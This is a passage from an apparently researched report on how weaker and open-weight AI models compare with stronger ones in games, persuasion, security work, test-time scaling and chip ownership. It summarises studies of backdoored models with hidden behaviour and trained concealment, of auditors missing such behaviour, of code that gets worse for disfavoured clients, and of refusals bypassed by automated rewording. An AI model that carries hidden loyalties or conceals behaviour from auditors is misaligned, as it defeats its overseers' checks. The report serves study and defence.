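A tool can also make a model less predictable. In matching pennies, one player wins if both make the same choice, and the other wins if they differ, so a player who spots the other's habits can exploit them. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) used a version with unequal prizes. An opponent that had learned the habits of Qwen3.8 27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card when compressed, gained 21.5 per cent more than it would have against perfect play. Giving the model access to a random-number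 tool cut that gain to 3.9 per cent. The small closed models had similar habits. An opponent could gain 25.8 per cent against Claude Haiku 5.5 without the tool and about zero with it.

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), the stronger models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1, were faster than people at working out how simple automated opponents played. The open-weight GPT-OSS-120B won less often as its games went on.

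A model's trust in its opponents' promises is harder to fix with a tool. *When Agents Lie* (2026) put one Llama agent among four GPT agents in games where players announced their plans before acting. The Llama agent tended to do what it had announced, while the GPT agents did not treat their announcements as binding. The Llama agent earned 0.82 points on average, compared with 2.37 for the others. Among Claude agents, it earned almost nothing. The disadvantage appeared mainly in games where breaking a promise takes money directly from players who keep theirs, such as when diners agree to order cheaply and split the bill.

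### Persuading voters

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models talk with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom about 707 political issues. Each model tried to persuade the participant to adopt one position, in a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

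Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Ten times as much training compute added 1.59 points to their persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. At the measured rate, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute to gain 3.5 points from scale alone.

A second model can make a small model more persuasive by choosing among its replies. Hackenburg and colleagues trained one to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one predicted to be most persuasive. Llama's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or beat the older version of GPT-4o.

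However, the model that chose the replies was itself a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service on 56,283 earlier conversations. A campaign group could run the Llama model on its own laptop, but OpenAI could have withdrawn the GPT-4o model. An open-weight model could perhaps have chosen the replies almost as well, though the researchers didn't test this. Writing 12 replies for each one sent also takes about 12 times as much inference.

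Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised persuasion by 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. This was a larger gain than a tenfold increase in training compute produced, and it cost less. But 29.7 per cent of the claims made by the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. A charity that must avoid misleading people would have to give up some of the gain in persuasion or check the claims first.

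The experiment compared persuaders with no persuader, so it can't show what happens when a voter hears a large model on one side and a small one on the other. Participants were also paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that few people may spend nine minutes discussing planning law with an AI model outside a survey. The effect on people who do take part is fairly durable, since about 40 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. If models of different sizes persuade almost equally well, much of the advantage goes to whoever can hold the most conversations, which depends on inference hardware and on getting people's attention.

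### Finding software flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. The company limited access to selected partners so that they could secure important systems first. This gave the partners an exclusive ability only if other models could not find such flaws.

Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), tested small, cheap models on two of the flaws that Anthropic had described. Fort founded AISLE, which sells its own system for finding flaws. He gave eight models the short piece of code containing one of the flaws, and all eight found it, including a model with 3.6 billion active parameters. The other flaw was subtler. One of the eight explained it fully, while another declared the code safe.

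After a reader's challenge, Fort also gave six models a corrected version of the first piece of code. Only GPT-OSS-120B recognised in all three trials that the flaw was gone, and three models reported a flaw every time. A small software team using one of those three would have to spend much of its time checking false alarms.

Critics objected that Fort had already done the hardest part by finding the right piece of code for the models. Semgrep, which also sells software for checking code, gave five models less help in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). Each model made eight attempts at each flaw with the whole file to search, and no attempt produced a fully correct account. When Semgrep supplied just the relevant function, all three closed models identified the easier flaw every time. Qwen 3.6-plus, which Semgrep counted as open-source, did so in seven of eight runs, and DeepSeek R1 did worst.

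The best public closed models therefore failed on whole files, as the others did. This test shows a gap between public models and Anthropic's results with Mythos, but little difference between closed and open-weight models. Part of the gap with Mythos may come from Anthropic's procedure, which used many parallel workers and repeated attempts.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the dispute, argues that other people drew much stronger conclusions from Fort's results than he did. Fort had said that his tests did not show that models could find flaws unaided in a large body of code. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, he distinguished the tests from AISLE's full system, which finds new flaws in heavily checked software. That system uses a range of models, including some of Anthropic's, so its success doesn't show that small models are enough.

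*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested three models on six flaws linked to Mythos. Each model was given the right file and three attempts at each flaw. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of its 18 attempts, Claude Opus in 1 and the open-weight Kimi K2 in none, although Kimi K2 proposed the most candidates. The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7 but gives an identifier from May 2025. Its version of Kimi K2 dates from July 2025, so the result may be weak evidence about newer open-weight models.

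Small models do much better when they are given a description of the flaw and have to reproduce it. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) tested twelve configurations of Qwen models on one 96-gigabyte card. Each configuration attempted ten tasks three times and succeeded in 12 to 21 of its 30 runs. Even a 4-billion-parameter model solved most of the six easier tasks, but the hard ones needed a 27-billion-parameter model.

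Compression made no clear difference to what the models solved. The full version of Qwen3.5 27B took 54 gigabytes and succeeded 18 times, while a compressed version with 14 gigabytes of weights, which would fit on a gaming graphics card, succeeded 19 times. In almost every run that García-Carrasco and colleagues examined, including failed ones, the model correctly identified the faulty function. The unsuccessful models couldn't turn the diagnosis into a working demonstration.

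Specialised training can help a holder of open-weight models do more with them. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation with Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a system of specially trained open-weight models that found five previously unreported flaws. The system did much worse when general-purpose models replaced them. On the most difficult tasks, the gap remained in July 2026. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 improved greatly on earlier open-weight models but had no verified successes on the hardest set of tasks.

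A model at that level can still be dangerous, because attackers don't need the best available model to threaten some networks. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the British and American agencies that tested Kimi K3 judged it able to attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had initial access.

The defender has to find flaws before anyone exploits them. Leading open-weight models are about four to seven months behind closed models in hacking, so a defender who relies on one may miss flaws that an attacker can find with a newer closed model. Anthropic expects defenders to benefit more in the long run, because they can fix code before releasing it, but thinks attackers could gain in the short term.

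### Running a weaker model for longer

Someone with a weaker model can give it more time, either by letting it reason for longer or by having it make many separate attempts at a task, which is called repeated sampling. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which each of K independent attempts succeeds with probability p. The chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

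A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts needs 69 attempts for an even chance, and the user still needs a way to check which one worked. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that an imperfect check sets a ceiling that no amount of hardware can raise. Suppose the check passes every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer that passes. The chance that this answer is right is:

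p / (p + (1 − p)f)

K does not appear in this formula, so more attempts raise the chance that some answer will pass, but not the chance that the passing answer is right.

| Right answers per attempt | Wrong answers that pass the check | Chance that an answer that passes is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | None | 100 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 5 per cent | 69 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 20 per cent | 36 per cent |
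| 1 per cent | 5 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 20 per cent | 5 per cent |

A model that is right 10 per cent of the time can never match the first-attempt accuracy of one that is right half the time by making repeated attempts if the check on its answers passes 20 per cent of the wrong ones. In the programming tests that Stroebl and his colleagues used, the best number of attempts was often below ten because accepting a wrong answer carried a penalty.

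Smaller models can gain more from extra compute when their answers are checked better. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combined several unreliable checkers, which let smaller models match larger ones on tests such as mathematics problems. There is still a limit, though, and *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) starts from the premise that extra compute is not enough when the method for choosing an answer is weak.

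Longer reasoning also can't supply a fact that the model never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) analyses a model that gets no outside information, however long it reasons. A clinic couldn't get the dose of a new drug by running an old model all night, but could get it quickly by giving the model the current prescribing guide.

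AISI found in March 2026 that each doubling of the number of tokens raised the success rate on hacking tasks by about the same amount. A weaker model that was 15 percentage points behind and gained three points per doubling would need five doublings, or 32 times as many tokens, to catch up. At the prices from AISI's simulated network attack, 32 times as many tokens from DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost about $38, less than half the price of a single attempt with Opus 4.5.

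But the opponent can also run its model for longer, and better models seem to gain more from the extra time. AISI extended its tests to software, mathematics, academic work and health care in July 2026. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that newer models benefited more than older ones. If both sides ran their models for twice as long, the gap between them could grow.

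As Ord had expected, extra time helped most where a model could check its own work, for instance by running code, and helped little where feedback was missing or slow. On a set of medical tasks, every model stopped improving within the standard budget. This limits both what a small hospital can gain by running its model overnight and how far a richer hospital can pull ahead by doing the same.

### Where relative ability decides

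Small models are already good enough for much routine work, at least in tests where no opponent is trying to make them fail. *AgentFloor* (2026) compared GPT-5 with 16 open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters on tasks that required software tools. The best open-weight model matched GPT-5 overall. GPT-5 did better on long tasks with many conditions to remember, but neither model was reliable on them. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) cites a 4-billion-parameter model that did about as well as the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on structured searches for information, but it also notes a substantial gap in open-ended science and in tasks that need broad knowledge.

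When a model faces an opponent, the harm from using a weaker one depends heavily on how much its user can lose from one mistake. In a sale, the owner can set a minimum price and have a simple program enforce it, so poor bargaining can lose only the part of the price above that minimum. In persuasion, the listener's resistance limits what even an excellent model can achieve, which may be why model size made so little difference. Security has no comparable limit, because a company whose model finds 95 of 100 serious flaws may still lose everything to an attacker who finds one of the other five.

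Politics contains all of these situations, and bargaining over bicycles may be a poor guide to it. A town negotiating with a company over a new data centre has no market price to compare with the offer, and a badly drafted clause could cost it money for 30 years. Residents can't opt out of a planning law the way the buyers and sellers in the experiments could refuse a deal. A small advantage worth a few dollars in a sale can decide a close vote or a court case. However, the agents in the experiments made deals without asking anyone, while a council has weeks to decide and can show the contract to a lawyer, who may catch what its model missed.

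Political bargaining also depends on who needs an agreement more. In Liang and Xu's experiment, this mattered more than the choice of model. When stronger and weaker models from the same company negotiated, the buyer got about 67 per cent of the gain if delay cost the seller more, but about 26 per cent if it cost the buyer more, a difference of roughly 40 points. Reversing which side had the stronger model made a difference of about 17 points. The exact figures depend on how large the cost of delay was, but it is plausible that need matters more than the model. A small country that buys all its gas from one neighbour would still be in a weak position with the best model.

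An agent may also fail to use a strong position. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) had models bargain over a house while varying how badly each side needed the deal. In the version without details of the house, GPT-4o-mini settled at about $225,000 whichever side had the advantage. In Emerson's terms, the alternatives that should have reduced a party's dependence had little effect on the price, because the agent didn't use them to push for a better one.

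The harm may be even harder for the losing side to notice in politics than in Project Deal. Anthropic's employees could compare four sets of results and still didn't reliably prefer the better ones, while a council sees only the contract it signed.

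## Tests of what a trainer can leave inside a downloaded model

A council that runs its own model has no provider watching its requests, but someone else chose the model's training data. Slanted political answers are common in downloadable models and fairly easy to measure. Weaker evidence suggests that some models write less secure code for customers the developer's home government dislikes. Researchers can also plant hidden behaviour in a model, but nobody has confirmed a deliberate case in a widely used release.

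Most of the tests concern Chinese models. Many of the best downloadable models are Chinese, and Chinese rules require AI services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". A news digest, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), found nothing in the rules specifically about publishing weights. But a developer that trains one model for both its public service in China and for download may pass the restrictions on to everyone who downloads it.

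### Political answers and refusals

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36 per cent. No American model refused more than 3 per cent of the time.

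A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models, although two of the other Chinese models did no worse than the American ones. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. The differences between Chinese and American models were much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology can't fully explain the differences on the more sensitive ones. Pan and Xu caution that they only compared existing models, so they can't prove that regulation caused the difference.

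Newer Chinese models tend to argue the official position instead of refusing to answer. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked models from six countries hundreds of questions in five languages. DeepSeek's latest model still refused often, but most other recent Chinese models rarely did. Some, however, openly criticised the government. For example, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights.

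In a November 2025 test by CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7 per cent when questioned in English. A school that checks a model only in English could therefore miss most of the slant that a pupil would get when using it in Chinese at home.

#### Help with political organising

Slant can also affect what a model will help people do. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities. They wrote each request in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. These are the refusal rates in English, in per cent:

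| Models | Activity in China | Same activity in a foreign democracy | Same activity in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

The Chinese models were especially likely to refuse to help people organise. They refused 54 per cent of requests for help mobilising others in support of the government, but only 42 per cent of requests for help expressing opposition to it without organising anyone. A model that drafts a complaint but won't help organise a petition doesn't help users combine forces, which is one of Emerson's remedies for dependence.

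The 86 per cent figure may be too high for someone running a downloaded copy, because Liu and colleagues couldn't separate restrictions in the weights from filters that a company adds to its service. The two small open-weight models in the last row, one American and one Chinese, showed a much smaller gap.

Refusals are also easy to get around. In a separate test, an automated search tried up to 64 rewordings of each request that the Chinese models had refused in English, and the models then helped with 74.5 per cent of these requests. On a local machine, such attempts cost little more than electricity, though most people would probably give up sooner.

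#### Effects on ordinary work

Political restrictions seldom interfere with ordinary office work. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), eight Chinese models refused to answer questions about company reports in 18 of 23,736 attempts (0.08 per cent), mostly because the text mentioned Chinese political leaders. The other models never refused. A further set of 20 refusals by Kimi K2.6 included six about Nintendo, whose annual report contained nothing politically sensitive.

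The consequences could be more serious for a foreign ministry. According to CEPA, a think tank, Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek concealed key information about Estonian security and added Chinese propaganda.

A trainer can also pass on a slant without meaning to. Fortune (2026) described research that found signs of Chinese state-coordinated media in the training of several Claude and GPT models. The models could reproduce distinctive phrases from that media 3 to 10 per cent of the time. Ozerov found that OpenAI's latest image model sometimes used official terms implying that Taiwan belongs to China. These tests mainly cover China, so they would miss a slant towards the American government or a developer's commercial interests.

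### Code that gets worse for some customers

Few customers can judge whether a program is secure, so insecure code is harder to detect than a slanted history answer, which a reader can check against a textbook. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1's downloaded weights. The company, which sells security services, used the raw weights to exclude any filters in DeepSeek's own service. It gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied a phrase about the client in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

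The model wrote code with serious flaws 19 per cent of the time when the prompt named no client, and 27.2 per cent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike tried 120 such phrases, so about six should pass the usual 5 per cent significance test by chance. But the phrases that led to significantly worse code included mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

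No ordinary customer would notice a difference this size. A firm would need about 400 programs written for each of the two client descriptions to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming the difference.

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* extends the test to four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6. When the user appeared to work for a US federal agency, one Chinese model produced 130 per cent more vulnerabilities, and two others produced 20 and 5 per cent more. Claude showed no increase. Refusals left only 1,016 of 3,389 runs to score, so the 5 per cent rise could easily be chance. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that the trials used both cloud services and locally hosted copies.

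A narrower but stricter test counts a program as insecure only if a working attack succeeds against it. Luria (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* that the company Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder build the same web service 190 times for each of several clients. Attacks broke into 70 per cent of the services for a US defence contractor and 59 per cent of those for a Chinese one. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 40. Telling the model to write secure code didn't remove the American contractor's disadvantage. But Hirundo had chosen this task because it showed the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

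Critics question both the importance of the result and the motives behind it. In *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, Uren (2026) points out that even the favoured client got insecure code more than half the time, so any customer would need other checks. Hirundo has a commercial interest, because it sells a remedy. Government tests also involve political interests. When NIST published CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, the US commerce secretary presented it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI".

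There is little reason to think the developers intended these flaws. Luria calls the earlier findings "early evidence of backdoors" (hidden ways in), but Booz Allen reports that the models "did not generate backdoors", and Hirundo concedes in an appendix that its test can't show intent. CrowdStrike considers deliberate training unlikely. It suggests that political training may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this association then spoiled unrelated work. The developers have not offered an explanation. DeepSeek didn't respond to a request for comment for *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026), and the news digest had found no reply from Qwen's team by 1 November.

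Running the model locally doesn't protect a customer from these flaws, because they are in the code the model writes. A security check that catches them would protect the customer whether or not anyone intended harm.

### Deliberately hidden behaviour

In experiments, researchers have trained models to behave normally except in chosen circumstances. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) cites work in which the exceptions survived later safety training. A holder therefore can't assume that a well-behaved model has nothing hidden in it.

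Inspection finds some hidden behaviour but misses a lot. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours and had an AI investigator look for them. The investigator's success varied greatly with the training method, and it did worse on models trained more thoroughly not to confess.

An inspector also does much better with a clean model for comparison. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes a test on models of only 270 million parameters, in which an AI inspector identified the tampered model in all 17 pairs of tampered and clean models. When it judged one model at a time, it flagged only 2 of the 17 tampered models and none of 21 clean ones.

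A holder who downloads a trainer's original release has no untampered version to compare it with. Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model contains something hidden. If its inspector catches 2 of every 17 tampered models and never flags a clean one, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 9 per cent. A company that buys a modified version of a well-known model is better placed because it can compare the new weights with the original ones.

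Access to the training data can also help. The same paper cites an inspector that had the data from a model's later training and could question the model from before and after that training. It raised an alarm in 56.2 per cent of its checks on eight harmful models, at a setting with a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent on harmless ones. However, most developers of open-weight models keep their data private. In *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, Willison quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that without the data nobody can conclusively rule out that a model adds backdoors to the code it writes.

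Newer methods may suit holders better. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports detecting planted behaviour in controlled settings without knowing what triggers it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applies a related method to released models and reports a "censorship-like signal" in some, including Chinese ones, though researchers had already found this kind of slant by asking models questions.

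Officials also fear that Chinese models could secretly send users' information abroad, but Albergotti writes that no solid evidence has ever shown this. A file of weights can't send anything by itself. The risk arises when someone who has downloaded the model gives it internet access or runs the code it writes without checking it.

No case has been confirmed, but that is only weak reassurance because inspectors miss so much. Still, a trainer who plants something in published weights leaves the evidence in every copy, and researchers with better methods may find it years later. That risk should be a stronger deterrent for a company that depends on its reputation than for a small group that expects to seize power before anyone looks, as in the hidden-loyalty scenarios that Davidson and colleagues worry about.

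### Removing a slant

Anyone with the weights can study them and try to change them. *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)* describes how an outsider did such experiments with a 9-billion-parameter model on a consumer graphics card. Companies have gone further and published modified models. Their own tests show large reductions in the share of censored or slanted answers:

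| Model and company | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, Interpretic AI | 113 sensitive questions from Pan and Xu's set | 86.7 per cent | 3.5 per cent |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Hirundo | Hirundo's own set of 500 | 89.8 per cent | 2.8 per cent |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, Hirundo | Hirundo's own set of 500 | 46.6 per cent | 4.0 per cent |

By 1 November 2026, the news digest had found no independent replication of the October tests. Interpretic has published neither its method nor the name of the AI model that judged the answers. It also warns that a fuller answer may still be wrong, so the 3.5 per cent doesn't mean the modified model is right the rest of the time.

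Hirundo's modified Qwen3-Coder seems to have lost little programming ability. On ten other programming tasks, it produced working programs about as often as the original. The main security test no longer showed significant differences between clients, although another comparison still showed worse code for the US contractor than for a neutral client. The ten tasks didn't test whether the model got worse at other work, such as translation or summarising reports.

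Another way to avoid the slant is to train a different model on a Chinese model's answers. The company CTGT did this with DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. Albergotti reports that the new model didn't inherit the censorship, though the test covered only one pair of models. Models trained this way can be much less capable. CTGT's did well on financial reasoning but scored far below the Chinese Kimi models.

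Removal was less complete in other tests. Ozerov found that some modified Qwen models were less favourable to China but that the original slant could "still creep out". The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line. These results may differ from the companies' partly because a company tends to test the topics it set out to correct, while an outsider may ask about other topics.

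Removing a slant also requires someone to decide what an unslanted answer is. Hirundo calls its version "Westernized", which may suit an American contractor better than an Indonesian ministry. Albergotti notes that the same techniques can also remove safeguards against helping criminals.

### Fixed weights and changeable services

Nobody can remotely alter a downloaded file. A university can test it and publish the results with a digital fingerprint that identifies the file. The results stay valid for everyone who runs that file in the same way, and if someone later finds a problem, every holder can check for it.

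The owner of a closed service can replace the model, change its hidden instructions or add a filter overnight, without telling customers. An audit in March may not describe the service in April. Some providers offer dated versions, but customers have to trust that the provider is running the version they chose. According to the news digest, the public project SpeechMap found an unusually high number of errors when it put political questions to Alibaba's commercial Qwen-Max, and interpreted them as a layer of censorship on top of the model's own.

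The owner of a service also knows who is paying and could give one government a worse model than another, which would be hard to discover from a single account. The maker of an open-weight model has to give everyone the same file. The model can still respond differently depending on what a prompt reveals about the customer, as the programming tests showed, but someone who has the file can leave the client's name out of the prompt or run the same task under several names and compare the results.

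A downloaded model also keeps its faults until the holder installs a correction. But a school that runs the model can rely on a university's tests of the same file. With a closed service, nobody outside the company can confirm that the school gets the model the university tested.

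## Records and surveys of who owns the hardware and who uses it

A school benefits from a fixed, inspectable model only if it has a machine to run it on. The weights are easy to get, but five American companies own about 71 per cent of the world's AI chips, and most recorded use of open-weight models happens on hosting companies' servers. However, tens of millions of Americans already have a computer that can run a small model.

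### Where people can rent AI chips

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) maps where six large cloud companies rent AI chips to any paying customer. Three of the companies are American (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three are Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). Each company divides its data centres into regions, and customers choose which region to use. In October 2023, the researchers checked every region for five types of Nvidia chip. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the chips.

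They then grouped countries by the best chip on offer.

| Group | Best chip for rent | Countries in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 (2020) or H100 (2023), suitable for training | 17, including the United States, China, Japan and India |
| Compute South | V100 (2017), better suited to running models | 13, including Brazil, Indonesia and Switzerland |
| Compute Desert | None | All others, including Kenya, Norway and Poland |

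The United States and China had 49 of the 101 regions with AI chips. Only nine regions, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands, had the H100, then the newest chip.

American export controls explain why China had no H100s for rent, but not why Brazil had none. Some of the ten experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed suggested that cloud companies put their best chips in the United States because most of the early demand for training was there, and a training job can run on another continent with little loss of performance. A voice assistant has to reply quickly, so it helps to run it near the user, and older chips were good enough for that.

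The larger version of the V100, an older chip, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 256. One V100 can hold the compressed 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from the hardware calculations, but an eight-chip server can't hold Nemotron 3 Ultra, and Ergo would need three servers. A country whose clouds still had only V100s in 2026 could run small open-weight models easily but would struggle with the largest ones.

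The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* applies the 2023 results to the organisation's 38 members, mostly rich countries. The six companies' clouds had chips suitable for training in 13 of them, chips suitable only for running models in four, and neither in the other 21. The OECD planned to extend the count to nine companies that together receive over 70 per cent of global spending on public clouds.

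Its current version uses software to query seven companies' systems regularly, and it looks at smaller areas within each region. The OECD sorts chips into those that can train models, those that can adapt and run them, and those that can only run them. It ranks each area by its best chip. The top rank includes both Nvidia's B300, a recent data-centre chip, and the RTX 6000 Ada, a card for desktop workstations. An area with a few RTX 6000 Adas therefore ranks as high as one with thousands of B300s.

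#### What a count of regions misses

Neither the original census nor the OECD's version measures how many chips a region has. Cloud companies keep those numbers secret, and none of the experts would or could supply them. The experts generally agreed that American regions probably had more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere, so counting regions probably understates the real inequality.

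The census also left out Google's own AI chips, smaller cloud companies, and machines that governments and firms keep for themselves. It classes Finland as part of the Compute Desert, although Finland hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD chips. It puts Switzerland in the Compute South, but according to Mozilla, a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. A government that builds its own machines can therefore have much more capacity, and more control over it, than its census category suggests.

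The most serious omission for political leverage is the nationality of the cloud companies. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that a cloud company must obey the laws of both its home country and the country where its data centre is located. Under the US Cloud Act of 2018, for example, American police can obtain warrants for data that American companies hold abroad. If a Brazilian ministry rents chips in an American company's data centre in Brazil, Brazilian courts have jurisdiction over the chips, but the company must also obey US law.

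### Which companies own the chips

Epoch AI tracks chips by owner instead of location. To compare different types, it converts them into H100 equivalents, so a chip that can do twice as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100 counts as two. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world total at that point, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. According to its *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone had about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of Google's share came from chips it designed itself.

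The remaining 29 per cent, or about 5.8 million H100 equivalents, belongs to everyone else, including Chinese companies, Elon Musk's xAI, specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and every university, hospital and ministry with an AI server. Independent organisations that run models on their own servers must therefore own well under 29 per cent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives no full breakdown of the smaller owners, so it can't be used to tell whether these organisations own 10 per cent or 1 per cent. It also leaves out chips smuggled into China.

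Epoch's ownership figures also don't show where the chips are. A Brazilian official could learn from the censuses that Brazil has AI chips, and from Epoch that American companies own most of the world's supply, but couldn't combine the two to find out how many of the chips in Brazil are controlled by Brazilian organisations.

#### Trainers as tenants

Some of the most powerful trainers own very few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents:

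| Laboratory | Compute used | 90 per cent range | Main owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The five laboratories together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Because new chips take time to install, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that about 16 million were in operation, which would give the five 38 per cent of the world's working capacity. If installation took twice as long as assumed, only 12 million would have been in operation and their share would be about half. The rest is used for other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see, making images and running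 open-weight models.

OpenAI and Anthropic thus rent hardware much as a small firm rents a server, though on a vastly larger scale. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay a competitor, xAI, up to $15 billion a year for all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. In Emerson's terms, a landlord has power over a trainer that can't quickly find as many chips elsewhere, but Anthropic has spread its dependence over several landlords. Anthropic also wants to own more of its hardware. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company's stock-market filing included plans for its own data centres.

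OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the world's compute is growing. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. Epoch calculates that if the two companies started with 20 per cent of the total and kept growing at those relative rates, they would double their share in two and a half years and have about 80 per cent within five. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because chip factories and investors might not keep up.

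This growth also means that anyone who buys a server and keeps it holds a shrinking share of total compute capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, an unchanged server's share would fall to about a seventh of its original level after two years. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, and at that rate the share would fall to about a twentieth. The server would still draft the same number of letters each day, but an opponent that kept buying new chips could produce far more than before.

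### What trainers do with their compute

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues judged that most AI compute went to inference. Leading developers' accounts show a different pattern in their own use. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of that spending went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

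Compute was split more evenly between research and development and inference in 2025. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development that year and $2.7 billion on inference for customers, a split of about 60 to 40. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after putting a larger share into research and development in 2024.

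These figures don't show that leading developers spend most of their compute on training in the narrow sense. Research and development includes reinforcement learning and the production of artificial training data, both of which involve a great deal of inference. It also includes many experiments that never lead to a released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much three companies spent on the final runs that produced their released models:

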